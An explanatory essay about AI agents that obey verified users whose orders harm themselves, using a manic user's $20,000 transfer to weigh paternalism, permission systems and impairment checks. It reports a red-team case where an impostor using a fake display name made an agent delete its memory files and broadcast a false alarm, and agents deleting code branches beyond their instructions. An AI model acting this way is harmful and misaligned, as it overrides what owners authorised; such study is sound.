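# When a verified user's order goes against the user's own welfare

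## What a login proves and what it leaves open

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks for a person, such as moving money, sending email in the person's name or deleting files. The user is the agent's principal, a term from the law of agency for the person on whose behalf an agent acts. Designers work hard to make an AI agent obey its principal and ignore impostors. That still leaves the case where an order is genuine but would harm the principal, who may be in no condition to give it.

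Suppose Maya, who has bipolar disorder, is awake at 3 a.m. in a manic episode. In the spring, when she was well, she connected an AI agent to her bank account and mailbox so it could make payments and send messages for her. Now she unlocks her phone, passes every security check, and tells the agent to send her savings of $20,000 to a stranger and email her resignation to her employer.

Both orders fit mania. Its symptoms include racing thoughts, exaggerated belief in one's abilities and a reduced need for sleep, and a systematic review, *Positive beliefs about mania held by individuals with bipolar disorder*, links it with gambling and excessive spending. Regret and guilt can follow the spending, according to *Financial technologies (FinTech) for mental health*. *Bipolar Disorder*, a survey of the illness, reports that people in a manic state often do not notice the change in themselves,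 and feel refreshed and in better shape than usual. This trait matters most for an AI agent, because Maya may well sincerely say yes if the agent asks whether she feels well enough to do this.

### Three questions about one order

Is this Maya? May this account do this? Is this an order that Maya is able to give now?

A login is evidence only of the user's identity. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard for access to government systems, defines authentication as proving possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or a security key, that belongs to the account. The strictest of its three levels requires two distinct factors and a cryptographic key that software cannot export. Meeting it gives very high confidence that the person logging in controls those authenticators. Even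 then, we have to infer that the person is Maya, since very few technical controls can detect a user who willingly hands a password to someone else.

In the guidelines, "authentication intent" means that the person must respond explicitly to each request, for example by pressing a button, because a phone's camera may capture a face while its owner is doing something else. This is meant to make it harder for malware to use a key without its owner's knowledge. Maya's tap on the button is evidence that she knew a login was taking place, but it doesn't show whether she could weigh the loss of $20,000.

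Authorization is the decision about whether a given actor may do a given thing. Whether the account may make this transfer depends on the bank's limits and on the permission Maya gave in the spring. That permission is a standing grant, which stays in force until it ends or she withdraws it. Her 3 a.m. message is a new order, and it passes if the grant covers transfers of any size. Permission is distinct from ability. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that has everything it needs to send a valid request to a broker but has no permission to place the trade.

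Some designs tie permission closely to identity. In *Binding Agent ID* (2025), a scheme for tying AI agents to their owners, the software drafts a credential that lists the task and the permissions, then checks by biometrics that the person at the device is the owner. If the check succeeds, the software signs the credential with the owner's private key, which grants the permissions. *MobileGrail* (2026), which sets safety rules for AI agents that operate phones, starts from the principle that the user's request determines what the agent may do. The user cannot override every limit, though. The agent may not send a sexually harassing text, for example, even if the user dictates the words and picks the recipient. But that rule protects the recipient, not a user such as Maya, whose transfer harms herself.

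Whether Maya is able to give this order now depends on her capacity, which is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. An impairment is a lasting or passing condition that reduces capacity, such as mania, delirium, intoxication or dementia. A diagnosis alone does not establish whether she has capacity. She may lack the capacity to give away her savings tonight and still have the capacity to order groceries, and clinicians have a test for telling such decisions apart. If she lacks capacity for this order, it may also lack authority, the standing that permits or requires an agent to act on it.

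The problem is milder with a chatbot that only answers questions. If Maya asks one how to send money to a stranger, she still has to open the bank's app, type the account number, read the warning and confirm. She may stop at any of those steps, or a sister may call. An AI agent does all of it in seconds, and then other people act on the result, as when the stranger withdraws the money or the employer accepts the resignation.

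The obvious safeguard is for the AI agent to check with its user before it finishes a task. This seems to help keep agents within what their users have authorized. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before completing the task, and in 21.6% of the rest. At 3 a.m., though, the agent would be checking with Maya, who gave the order, so her confirmation may not protect her.

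### Five cases that produce the same order

The bank's record of the transfer would look the same on several other nights.

Maya's case, already described, is one of impairment. Facts will not help much, since she knows the size of her savings but now weighs losing them differently. Time may help, because manic episodes end, so the fitting response is to protect her options until she can decide for herself. People can also have reduced capacity without a psychiatric illness. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for human-centred AI agents, lists fatigue, grief, illness, stress and financial pressure among the things that can temporarily lower a user's ability to evaluate influence.

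Suppose instead that Maya is not manic but in crisis, meaning that she is in acute distress and at risk of seriously harming herself. A crisis may remove capacity, but on this night hers is intact, and she is making the transfer and resigning to settle her affairs. The transfer matters mainly as a sign of the danger she is in. Blocking it would keep the money in her account but would not make her safer. She urgently needs contact with a person who can help.

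On another night Maya is well, but the stranger has lied to her, perhaps by posing as her bank. She is reasoning correctly from a false premise. She needs the missing fact, and a delay helps only until she has received and understood it. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law could require warning labels on dangerous goods without any loss of liberty, because a buyer cannot want to remain ignorant of the danger.

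Maya may instead be giving the order because someone standing behind her has threatened her. She has all the facts and weighs them well, and she complies because refusing would be worse for her. She learns nothing new from a warning, and if the AI agent asks whether she is sure, she has to say yes. The person threatening her can also read the screen, so a visible refusal might put her in more danger than the transfer would. Any help has to be discreet and probably has to come from outside.

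Maya may also simply be making an unwise decision, one that others think is bad but that she has the capacity to make. She works nights, so 3 a.m. is her lunch break. She has disliked her job for two years, and the stranger's appeal for his daughter's surgery moved her. The AI agent can reasonably ask her to confirm the amount, but after that it has no good reason to stop her from sending the money.

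The American philosopher Joel Feinberg offers a way to sort these nights by how voluntary Maya's choice is. *Book Review* (Stick, 1988), which discusses Feinberg's *Harm to Self*, describes a truly voluntary choice as one made rationally, without ignorance of the facts and without coercion. Mania casts doubt on whether Maya chose rationally, the lie on whether she knew the facts, and the threat on whether she chose freely. Her unwise decision meets all three conditions. Her decision in crisis might too, though the pull to intervene is strongest in that case.

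The right response also depends on Maya's situation. A hold, a time-limited delay before the AI agent carries out an order, suits her if she is manic but may endanger her if a threatening man is standing beside her. A message about crisis support could matter a great deal if she is in despair, but she would find it baffling and perhaps insulting if she is simply a night worker.

### Mill's bridge and Feinberg's distinction

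Mill's general rule is that when a person's conduct affects only their own interests, others may advise them, persuade them or avoid them, but may not compel them. He considers a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn the man, anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wishes, and he does not wish to fall in the water. If harm is possible but not certain, only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others may warn him but not hold him back. Mill makes an exception for a child, for someone delirious, and for someone in a state of excitement or absorption "incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty".

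The argument for seizing the man gives little reason to stop Maya. He does not want to fall into the river, but she wants the stranger to have the money, and there is time to warn her before the AI agent sends it. The exception for excitement gives much more reason to stop her, because a manic episode is close to what Mill describes.

Feinberg's *Legal Paternalism* (1971) made the exception the main rule. Feinberg concluded, as quoted in *Mill versus Paternalism*, that the state may prevent harmful self-regarding conduct only when the conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when a temporary intervention is necessary to establish whether it is voluntary. Pope's *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* (2004) defines paternalism as restricting a person's self-regarding conduct primarily for that person's own good. It is soft when the conduct is not substantially voluntary and hard when it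 is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* uses the bridge example to show the difference. A soft paternalist who cannot make the man understand a warning may hold him to find out whether he knows the state of the bridge. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let him go, while a hard paternalist may sometimes keep holding him.

Soft paternalism therefore allows someone to delay Maya's transfer while checking whether the choice is really hers, and to protect her savings if it is not. It does not allow anyone to block the night worker's gift. When a user in crisis still has the capacity to decide, it supports a short check but, on its own, not much else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument for such a check that does not simply rank welfare above choice: people know they can become depressed, so they would agree at least to a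 short intervention to find out whether they were depressed and to try to treat it.

Declining an order may not count as paternalism. The encyclopedia's definition requires an interference with the person's liberty or autonomy, which its author calls the trickiest condition to capture. Maya can still send the money herself through her bank's app. This argument is weaker for a principal who depends on an AI agent for every payment, and it fails if the agent lets Maya believe the money was sent, because the encyclopedia treats lying as a clear case of interference.

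### How far "not voluntary enough" can stretch

Nearly everything now depends on what Feinberg means by "voluntary". Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that, for Feinberg, a choice is protected if it is voluntary *enough*, and the required level rises with the size and irreversibility of the threatened harm. This is sensible, since an order to send a stranger $20,000 deserves more scrutiny than an order to send $20. But a choice can be less than fully voluntary because of emotion that clouds thinking, faulty reasoning, or a lack of careful consideration, as well as coercion or factual mistake. Many ordinary choices have at least one of the first three defects, so anyone who dislikes a choice can find some haste or emotion in it, point to the stakes, and declare it not voluntary enough.

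Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, accuses Feinberg of stretching soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are actually hard paternalism. One of Arneson's examples, a law that makes people wear bright red in the woods during the hunting season, shows how this can happen. Feinberg can defend the law as soft because some walkers would never think of the risk, and can also cite the costs to hospitals and the distress of the hunters. Arneson then supposes that every walker knows the risk, that insurance covers the costs and that the hunters feel no regret. The law still seems sensible to Arneson, so preventing harm to the walkers must have been its justification all along. By Pope's account, Feinberg eventually concedes, in the last volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, that paternalistic reasons always have some weight, though rarely enough to override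 a person's choice.

Arneson and Pope both think hard paternalism is sometimes right, so they do not conclude that people should leave Maya alone. Pope wants its defenders to argue for it openly and to meet strict conditions, including strong evidence, a significant harm and no gentler alternative. Someone who opposes hard paternalism can use the same criticism to narrow the grounds for stepping in. Arneson mentions a driver who impetuously decides to race on a foggy road. The decision is entirely in character, and the driver would resent any suggestion that it was somebody else's.

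For an AI agent, the criticism matters mostly as a point about evidence. Feinberg observed in a footnote that perfectly rational people can have desires that other rational people find unreasonable, so one unreasonable choice is not strong evidence of general irrationality. Several nights without sleep, or a flood of messages unlike her usual ones, would be evidence about Maya's state of mind. The size of the gift is a reason to look for such evidence but a poor substitute for it, because the night worker is also giving away $20,000.

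## How agent permission systems treat the user's own orders

Maya's transfer to the stranger's account passes every permission check. The checks establish who she is, what she has allowed the AI agent to do, and whether the agent is staying within those limits. They don't use evidence about her state of mind.

### Following the transfer

The login comes first. Maya's phone matches her face, and the agent's app opens a session in her name.

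The bank then checks a token, a piece of signed data that software presents in place of a password. Many such tokens follow OAuth 2.0, the standard used to connect one app to an account in another. OAuth had to let access continue after the user went offline. This lets software pay a user's bills while she sleeps, but it also means that a permission she gave in the spring can still work months later, whatever has happened to her since.

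*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends this standard to AI agents. Under its scheme, a bank can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person granted the permissions it is using. Three tokens carry this information. An ID token, the same as in any everyday login, identifies Maya. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. A delegation token, signed by Maya, links the other two and should include an expiry date or a way to check whether she has revoked it.

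Her signature is meant to prevent forgery and ensure that she knowingly granted the listed privileges. She did, because she was well when she signed in the spring. But the bank is relying on the signature at 3 a.m. on a different day, and it is evidence only of her condition when she signed.

The token's scope is what it permits. South and colleagues separate the tasks an agent may perform from the resources it may use, such as accounts, files and tools. They would rely mainly on resource rules in a machine-readable language, because ordinary software can enforce those exactly, while a language model may misread a phrase like "sensitive data". The user can still write her wishes in plain English, which a model turns into formal rules for her to review. Maya's rules allow payments from her savings and messages from her mailbox, with no cap on either. A $500 cap would have stopped the transfer,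 but she could have lifted it tonight if she also approves changes to the rules.

*Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI*, a blog post on access control, describes a policy check that runs while the agent works. The agent makes a plan and proposes an action, and a policy engine evaluates the proposal against the rules and the current circumstances. If the engine refuses, the agent looks for another way. The post recommends tying permission to the purpose of an action as well as to the agent's identity, so that an agent assigned to book a flight could not use the same card to buy a watch. Maya's transfer would pass this check, since its purpose is to do what she has just asked.

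At the tool call, the command that makes the payment, the danger is that the payment differs from the one the user approved. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the payments-technology company ChainIT, proposes computing a short code from the payer, payee, amount and other details. Any material change produces a different code, and a single-use credential releases only the payment that matches, as Maya's does.

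Before the money leaves, the system may show her the payee and the amount and ask her to confirm. She taps yes.

| Step | What it checks | What would have stopped the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The person at the phone can open Maya's account | A face that does not match |
| Token | The agent holds a current permission from Maya | A forged signature, an expired date or a revocation |
| Scope | The permission covers this payment | A cap below $20,000, or no access to savings |
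| Policy decision | The payment serves the agent's task | A payment unrelated to her order |
| Tool call | The payment is the one she ordered | A different payee or amount |
| Confirmation prompt | Maya agrees | A tap on "no" |

The resignation email goes the same way, with permission to use her mailbox in place of permission to use her savings.

### Where the user's authority comes from

Zhou and Zhang's survey of recent research, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), defines four terms that are easy to confuse. Authority is the range of resources a principal may access and effects it may produce. (This is narrower than authority in the sense of standing.) A permission is a policy entry that allows a specific operation. A grant delegates part of the user's authority to an agent, under stated conditions and within any limits an organization sets. An approval is an explicit confirmation,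 from the user or a designated reviewer, that allows a sensitive operation or enlarges the grant.

In these terms, Maya's authority covers everything she may do with her money and her mailbox. "May send payments from savings" is a permission, her decision in the spring was a grant, and her tap at 3 a.m. is an approval. Because the grant and the approval both come from her, her approval can widen the grant if it is too narrow for what she wants tonight.

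The survey also states formally what it means for a system to respect the user's limits:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

When a system puts a user's approved policy into practice through credentials and rules, those controls must not allow any effect that, described in the policy's own terms, the policy forbids. In the survey's example, a user lets an agent send a summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that covers sending mail in general. The mail service could then deliver the summary to Bob, and the credential would still be valid.

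Maya's policy allows payments of any size to anyone, so the transfer satisfies the formula. The formula compares the agent's possible actions with the user's policy. It doesn't test the policy itself, or whether the user can exercise judgment when she gives an order under it.

Zhou and Zhang recognize that a valid credential is not enough. Suppose a user allows an agent to buy one item, and the agent hands the job to two others, each with permission to buy one. Neither exceeds its limit, but the user ends up with two items. A payment may also time out and go through twice, or the user may revoke the grant while a request is pending. The system therefore needs to record what agents have spent, which requests are unresolved and which grants are still in force. This comes close to Maya's problem, since a permission can be sound when she gives it and unsound when an agent uses it. But the survey's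 examples all involve changes in the task. Some recent proposals go further and try to check the person's condition as well.

Security researchers have good reason to concentrate on the agent. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) call the human user "the root of authority" and treat the language model as the part that an attacker is most likely to capture. They require that an agent be unable to exceed what the user delegated, even when an attacker controls it completely. They built a typical system, in which every agent holds the same broad credential and the model decides what it may do, and all four attacks they tried on it succeeded. They then added a broker, a small program outside the model that checks every tool call, and it blocked all four. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 available actions with the broad credential and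 an average of 1.5 with the broker. The test environment was synthetic, and Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The result is still unsurprising, because an agent with a narrower credential can do less damage.

The broker would allow Maya's transfer because it is exactly the task she delegated. Her case slightly resembles one of the four attacks, the confused deputy, in which an attacker manipulates an agent with legitimate authority into using it for the attacker's ends. Dantuluri and Sundi write of this attack, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended," but Maya does intend the transfer.

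In the ChainIT design, an organization's records state who may spend money, for what purposes and up to what amount, and can require more than one person to agree. When an AI agent's payment goes to a new payee or exceeds the usual value, a person with independent authority must approve it. The company can limit a finance director's orders because the director's authority comes from the company, but nobody else has that power over Maya's use of her own savings.

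Blackburn and colleagues also sort payments into risk tiers, based on the amount, the history with the payee, whether the payment can be reversed and whether the behaviour is unusual. Maya's transfer would probably land in the highest tier. The tier determines how strictly the system verifies the payment, for instance by checking a credential's status live instead of relying on a stored copy. Stricter verification would make it more certain that the order came from Maya. An organization can also set the system to hold or review payments, but it has to decide for itself when.

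### OpenClaw's trusted operator

OpenClaw is an open-source program that people run on their own devices. It connects a language model of their choice to their chat apps, files and command line. Its developers' *Security trust model* ranks three priorities for the user. The first is to decide who can talk to the agent, the second is to decide where the agent can act, and the third is to assume that someone may manipulate the model and limit the damage this could do.

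Messages reach the agent through a program called the gateway. On most chat channels, according to OpenClaw's *Security*, an unknown sender gets a pairing code and the gateway does not process the message. Anyone who has authenticated counts as a trusted operator. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* describes a write scope for sending messages and using tools, another scope for handling approval requests, and an admin scope that includes all the rest. A team can give its members narrower roles, such as a guest whose new sessions must run in a sandbox, sealed off from the rest of the computer. But OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* presents roles as a way to organize people who already trust each other. If Maya installed OpenClaw for herself at home, she could leave roles out and would be the administrator.

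By default, the OpenClaw agent can run commands on its host computer without asking for approval. The developers describe this as intentional and not a vulnerability in itself. They also list kinds of security report that they close without action. These include reports of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads, unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. The list also includes reports that assume hostile users share a single gateway, which OpenClaw does not support, and reports about an operator's ordinary access to the chat history.

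An owner's harmful order is, unsurprisingly, not on that list. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* covers adversarial threats, arranged by the stages of an attack from reconnaissance to impact, and no attacker was involved in Maya's transfer. If she reported it as a flaw, the maintainers could fairly answer that nobody had bypassed anything.

One sentence in the OpenClaw trust model does describe her night. The developers observe that most failures are cases in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked", rather than exotic exploits. Their first remedy is to control who can message the bot. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also focuses on who gives the orders, warning that OpenClaw may accept instructions from any participant once a user connects it to a shared channel such as Slack.

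### An impostor's order and an owner's order

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026) tested what happens when the wrong person gives the orders. They ran six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines with email, persistent storage, unrestricted command-line access and Discord accounts. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to break them. This kind of test can show that a weakness exists, but not how often it would cause trouble.

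One of the agents, Ash, belonged to a man called Chris. A researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users, and Ash refused and referred the requests to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. This failed because Ash checked the account's Discord user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes.

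The researcher next opened a new private channel under the same false name. From that channel, Ash could not see the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had recorded, and it accepted the display name and the tone of the messages as proof of identity. On the researcher's instructions, Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character description and records of interactions with people. The researcher also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access.

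Shapira and colleagues suggest a simple, partial fix, which is to write the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's standing instructions so that it can check the ID in every channel. This is harder for an agent that works across many platforms, because some may offer no stable ID. On those platforms, the owner might need to prove his identity with a cryptographic key or a second factor.

If the real Chris had sent the same instructions from his own account during a manic episode, his user ID would have matched in both channels, and a cryptographic key would have made the match even more certain. Ash would have had even better grounds for deleting the files.

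The same goes for a later experiment. One of the researchers impersonated Chris again, falsely told Ash in an emergency message that a named man was trying to harm him, and instructed it to spread the word as widely as possible. Ash emailed its contacts, and several were asking about the message within minutes. A reliable identity check would have stopped the impostor. But an owner with paranoid delusions would pass the check and might sincerely send the same warning, which could damage both his own reputation and an innocent man's.

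### What a confirmation prompt can catch

A second check is useful when it can catch a mistake the first one missed. Suppose a user who is well mistypes one payment in a hundred and overlooks the mistake on the confirmation screen one time in ten. Only one payment in a thousand then goes out wrong, because mistyping has little to do with how carefully she reads the screen a moment later. Maya's order and her answer to the prompt, however, have the same cause. Giving away her savings seems like a wonderful idea to her tonight, so she confirms the order when asked.

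South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users who see too many requests approve them without checking them properly. They recommend fixed rules for common cases and prompts for rare or sensitive ones. That is sensible advice, but it wouldn't help Maya, who could read a single, clearly worded prompt in full and still tap yes. A confirmation call from a person has the same weakness when the customer sincerely wants the payment to go ahead, as happened when Barclays called Mrs Philipp, the deceived customer in an English court case.

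Permission prompts are much better at catching an agent's mistakes than the user's own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal log of misbehaviour by its agents. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. Another tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeager models taking initiative in ways the user did not intend. The user's judgment is sound in such cases, so a prompt that names the branches gives the user a real chance to stop the deletion.

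According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, approvals reduce the risk of accidental execution and do not separate one user's powers from another's. For commands on connected devices, an approval covers the exact command, its arguments and the folder in which it runs. If someone alters an approved script before it starts, the software blocks it, although the developers call this protection best-effort. Prompts can also expose an impostor if they go somewhere the impostor cannot answer. If a request had gone to Chris's own phone, he would have learned that someone was about to wipe his agent.

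Permission systems may occasionally protect an impaired user. When a command needs approval and nobody responds in time, OpenClaw blocks it by default. A drunk user who falls asleep before approving a deletion would wake up with the files intact. Maya, who hardly feels the need for sleep, benefits less from this.

OpenClaw has also introduced an optional mode that asks the user less often. According to its *Safer Than YOLO*, commands on an approved list run immediately, and a second model reviews the others. The reviewer may allow a single low-risk command, and anything ambiguous or riskier goes to a human. This is a reasonable way to supervise an agent, but if the owner is impaired, it sends the most dangerous commands to the person least able to judge them. The reviewer could not detect the impairment either, because it receives only the command, its arguments and some technical details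 about the computer, not the fifty excited messages that Maya sent beforehand.

### The designers' defence

Builders of these systems could reply that the systems should work this way, because owners need to know what their agents will do. An owner can't rely on an agent that pays the rent in most months but withholds it when the owner's messages seem strange. *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI* argues that language models should not make authorization decisions at all, because enforcement has to be deterministic, consistent and auditable. Dantuluri and Sundi add that if the model controls access, an attacker who captures the model can grant himself access. By the same reasoning, if the model could overrule the owner, an attacker who captured it could also lock the owner out.

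In another episode, a researcher who did not own Ash scolded it for something it had actually done wrong and kept demanding more. Ash removed names from its memory files, agreed to leave the server and stopped responding to other users, though it still announced that it was done responding each time someone new addressed it. This lasted until Chris told Ash that it owned the server and could throw out anyone who wanted it gone. Ash replied, "Understood. I'll stay." Shapira and colleagues observe that the owner could have ended the episode at any point.

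If AI agents could disregard orders from an owner who seemed unwell, manipulators would have a new way to interfere. A former partner could tell Maya's agent that she was manic again and that it should ignore her instructions. Because she has a diagnosis, the claim would sound plausible even when she was well.

The OpenClaw announcement promises to "protect people without taking away operator choice", and the old default stays in place while users try out the new mode.

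Finally, they can say that access control was never meant to judge the owner. A front-door lock that opens to the right key works properly, even if the person holding the key is drunk. *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI* observes that lasting permissions work for people "because we trust people in roles to exercise judgment". It calls for tighter limits on agents because they have not earned the same trust.

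This argument is a strong case against letting a model improvise about its owner's mental state, but a weaker one against any safeguard. A rule that holds every payment above $5,000 to a new payee until noon is as predictable as a password check. Letting Maya choose such a rule while she is well would respect her choice, provided she could not cancel it at 3 a.m. with one more tap. Trusting people's judgment is reasonable on most nights, but it rests on a factual assumption that is false tonight. The AI agent is also not much like a lock, because a lock plays no part in what the owner does once he is inside, while the agent itself makes the payment and sends the resignation.

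## Permission checks that depend on the person's condition

Many kinds of permission become outdated, as Maya's has tonight, and security engineers have spent decades developing ways to make access depend on current conditions. They designed these methods for problems like stolen laptops and empty accounts, not manic episodes, but some of the methods could also take a user's state into account.

### Checking again during use

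An ordinary permission check happens once, before access begins. Usage control, a model that the computer scientists Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu developed in the early 2000s, lets a system keep checking until the use ends. A decision can depend on attributes of the user and the resource, on duties the user has to perform, such as accepting a licence, and on conditions such as the time of day. If a requirement is no longer met during use, the system withdraws access. The use itself can also change the attributes being checked. For example, a prepaid phone call runs down the caller's balance, and the network ends the call when the money is gone.

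A usage-control system could treat hours without sleep as an attribute of Maya. If she had told the AI agent to send the stranger $1,000 every ten minutes, a new check before each payment could stop the series after the third. But repeated checks help only with actions that take time, and a single transfer or an email is over in a second. To make them useful for Maya's orders, somebody would have to add a hold between the order and the payment.

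Risk-adaptive access control estimates the risk of granting a request at that moment and weighs it against the person's need for access, instead of applying a fixed rule. The estimate uses facts about the person, the device, the network and current threats. If the need is great enough, the system may grant a request it would otherwise refuse as too risky. US defence researchers worked on this approach in the 2000s, partly because rigid clearance rules could keep people from information they urgently needed.

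Banks and email providers use a simpler version of this check when they ask for a second proof of identity after a login from a new country. More proof of identity would not help Maya. Weighing how urgent a request is would be more promising, since a gift to a stranger can nearly always wait until noon and a taxi to the hospital cannot. A system could treat the two differently without forming any opinion about her state of mind.

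The service that makes a decision often lacks the latest facts. For security events, the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, has the Shared Signals Framework (SSF), which lets one company alert another, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), a set of standard alerts. When malware infects an employee's laptop, for example, the service that manages the laptop can notify the employer's email provider, which can then end the employee's session at once instead of waiting for the access token to expire.

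An alert about mania could be sent over the same channel, though CAEP does not define such an alert. It would disclose health information to companies that Maya has never told about her diagnosis. A mistaken or malicious alert could also lock her out of her bank, mailbox and phone account at the same time.

### Codes that report a threat

A duress code lets a user log in while secretly signalling that someone is forcing them to. Many burglar alarms accept two codes. Either one switches the alarm off, but the second also silently alerts the monitoring company that the owner is being coerced. Designers have to assume that criminals know about such codes. Jeremy Clark and Urs Hengartner, in *Panic Passwords* (2008), consider attackers who make a victim log in repeatedly or hand over more than one password. The screen therefore has to look the same whichever code the victim enters.

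A duress code suits the night when a man is standing behind Maya and threatening her. She enters the code, the AI agent appears to obey, and the bank alerts someone who can help. The screen shows something false, but Maya chose this arrangement herself and only the man is deceived. Using a duress code for payments raises a problem that burglar alarms mostly avoid, because the man can wait for the $20,000 to reach his account. A bank could reduce the danger by delaying every customer's large payments to new payees, so that he would expect the money to arrive late.

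Duress codes don't help Maya when she is manic, because the user has to recognize the danger and decide to report it. A victim of coercion can do this because their judgment is intact, but Maya feels better than she has in months and sees no danger to report.

### A car that refuses to start

Alcohol ignition interlocks already prevent many owners from starting their own cars. An interlock is a breath tester wired to a car's ignition. The driver blows into it, and the car will not start if the reading is above a set limit. The driver must also take further tests on the road. If the driver fails one, the device records the failure and may sound the horn, but it leaves the engine running because a sudden stop in traffic would be dangerous. Courts and licensing authorities usually impose interlocks after a drink-driving conviction.

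Interlocks are effective among drivers with an earlier conviction, according to *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A systematic review by Elder and colleagues (2011) found that re-arrest rates were a median of 67% lower among drivers with interlocks than in comparison groups, but that the advantage disappeared once the devices came off. This is less of a concern for an AI agent, because a safeguard for Maya needs to work only while the episode lasts.

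The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) counts more than 5.7 million starts blocked by in-car breathalyzers since 2006, including more than 336,000 in 2025 (Walford, *In-Car Breathalyzers Have Stopped 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts*, 2026). The count doesn't measure how many crashes the devices prevent, because one driver may try several times in an evening and most drunk journeys end without a crash.

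The task of an interlock is easier than that of any system that tries to judge Maya. It measures the alcohol in a driver's breath and compares the result with a set limit. In most cases, a public authority has already decided that the driver should have one. It also blocks only driving, so the driver can still phone for a taxi.

Congress wants to extend the idea to drivers who have done nothing wrong. A November 2021 law ordered NHTSA to require technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The technology may monitor how the person drives, measure blood alcohol against the legal limit, or both. It must work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean without any direct action by the people in the car. The final rule was due in November 2024, although the law allows an extension of up to three years. Fix noted in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026) that, as of 24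 October 2026, the agency had neither issued nor formally proposed a rule.

The main obstacle is accuracy. NHTSA estimates that a system for detecting drunk drivers that was right 99.9% of the time could still make millions to tens of millions of mistakes a year, counting both the sober drivers it stopped and the drunk ones it missed. That estimate looks low, because Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and one mistake in every thousand trips would come to 227 million. The agency knows of no technology whose makers claim to come close to 99.9%. Mania would probably be harder to detect than drunkenness, because it has no legal limit and no chemical to measure.

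The stakes also differ, because a drunk driver whom the check misses may kill a stranger. In 2023, crashes involving at least one driver over the legal limit killed 12,429 people in the United States, about 30% of all road deaths. The risk to strangers justifies more intrusion than a risk to Maya's own savings does. But a false alarm usually does more harm when it strands a sober driver at night than when it delays a payment until noon.

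A car that detects impairment must still identify the kind and choose a response, and NHTSA listed both among the remaining challenges in a January 2024 notice. A drowsy driver needs sleep, while a distracted one needs to look at the road. The agency thought that keeping a parked car still would probably work, but that stopping a moving car in its lane could have "significant unintended consequences". AI agents can face the same difficulty halfway through a task. An agent can safely decline to begin a house move, but it may leave its user homeless if it stops between ending the old lease and signing the new one. In 2026 NHTSA was seeking approval to study a gentler response, a warning light on the dashboard.

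Congress is divided over whether to pay for the rule. In January 2026 the House rejected a ban on funding it, 268 to 164, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a funding bill with a similar ban, 34 to 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'* (2026). The amendment says only that the Transportation Secretary "may study" the technology.

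Opponents of the law fear a "kill switch" and a loss of privacy. MADD (2026) replies that the law authorizes neither remote shutdown nor the sharing of driving data, and cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that full implementation would save more than 10,000 lives a year. The same fears would be more justified for an AI agent that monitored its user's state of mind, because the agent can read her mail.

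### A proposal to track the person's state

Bucci, Caballero and Karp propose in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* that permission systems should track whether the user can still endorse what her AI agent is doing. They wrote this 2026 editor's draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops digital identity standards. The draft calls for standards work and is not yet a standard.

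If a program checks that a file is safe and opens it a moment later, somebody can swap the file in between. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Bucci and colleagues find the same flaw in delegation, because a system checks authority when it issues a permission and then relies on the result long afterwards. They call the danger "the valid request made for an invalid reason", and propose that systems evaluate authority at the moment of each action.

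Revoking permissions solves only part of the problem. An employer can cancel a worker's access on the day she leaves, but Maya's condition changes gradually, and no single event marks when her permission becomes unsafe. She would also have to cancel it herself.

Bucci and colleagues use the term "subject agency state" for the degree to which a person can currently authorize, redirect, revoke or confirm what an agent does for her. They define five states and draw on the law of capacity, research on interruptions to computer users, and work on helping people make their own decisions.

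| State | Signs | What the AI agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The person is present, coherent and reachable, and her pattern of use is as expected | Follow her current orders and accept new permissions |
| Temporarily unavailable | She is away for an expected, limited time, for example asleep or travelling | Continue under her earlier instructions without alerting anyone |
| Impaired | She is present but departs from her expected pattern, or responds less | Do only what she authorized in advance for this state, and set new orders aside until she recovers |
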